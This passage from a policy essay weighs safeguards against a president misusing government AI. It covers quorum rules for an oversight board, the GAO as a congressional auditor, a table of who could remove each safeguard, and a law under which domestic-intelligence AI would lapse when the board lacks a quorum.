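The board's quorum rule also worked in the president's favour. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules among the ways Congress could still limit presidential control after *Slaughter*, because an agency that lacks enough members can't act. Such rules help when the danger is a regulator that does too much, but a watchdog that loses its quorum stops opening investigations, which may be what the government wants.

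### Where to put a new watchdog

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in his majority opinion in *Slaughter* that Congress may set up "independent agencies to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. An AI watchdog that belonged to Congress would therefore be better protected from a president. The obvious host is Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Forethought proposes equipping GAO to audit AI in national security work. GAO already examines government AI. It found that the White House budget office's AI guidance did not adequately address eight of ten privacy challenges, according to the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the executive branch.

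GAO has weaknesses too. It can criticise an agency but not order it to switch a system off, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The Justice Department has also long resisted GAO's reviews of intelligence agencies. Only Congress can remove GAO's head, but the president nominates him for a 15-year term. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* page lists a November 2026 hearing on Trump's choice, Eric Ueland, who has worked in both Trump administrations. The protection from removal that would help an independent auditor would also keep a partisan one in office long after the president had left.

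### Whether a determined leader could remove the safeguards

Leicht concedes that none of his measures is "government-proof under the most adversarial circumstances". But the safeguards differ in who can remove them and whether anyone would notice.

| Safeguard | Who could remove or disable it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI for Congress and the courts | A developer that stops supplying it, or officials who withhold records | Yes for the model, often not for the records |
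| Approval by statute | Congress and the president together, or officials who ignore the law | Yes if Congress repeals it, perhaps not if officials ignore it |
| Limits trained into a model | The developer, or an agency able to retrain its copy | Only if somebody tests that copy |
| Logs | The agency that keeps them | Only if an outside body has a copy |
| Oversight board | The president, unless the courts stop him | Yes |
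| Congress's auditor | Congress | Yes |

Forethought's researchers reply that a leader can't remove some safeguards alone, such as the terms of a contract, which a government can't rewrite without the supplier's consent. The department couldn't rewrite Anthropic's two bans on its own, but it changed suppliers and punished the company. Needing someone's consent protects the public only while the government has no good substitute for what that person provides. The phone and internet companies are in a stronger position, because the NSA can't collect their customers' messages without them.

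The researchers also think that safeguards can stop opportunists, and that those that cost little to run should survive longer because a leader will find it harder to give an innocent reason for scrapping them. This seems right, but the difficulty of finding such a reason offers little protection against a president willing to act without one. The January 2025 emails removing LeBlanc and Felten gave no cause.

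A public removal can at least serve as a warning. People who followed the subject knew within days that the oversight board had lost its quorum, but that didn't restore it, because the government didn't need the board for anything it wanted. The appointment of Bill Pulte as acting intelligence director in 2026 had a much greater effect because Section 702 was about to expire. Democrats who distrusted him could refuse to renew it, and it lapsed.

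Congress could build that kind of leverage into an AI law. For example, permission to use AI in domestic intelligence could lapse whenever the oversight board had lacked a quorum for 90 days. A president who fired its members would lose the use of that AI unless he nominated replacements the Senate would accept. A hostile Senate could abuse this rule to shut down a useful programme by refusing every nominee. The law could reduce that danger by letting the remaining members, or the leaders of both parties in Congress, name temporary replacements, if the courts accepted appointments made without the president.
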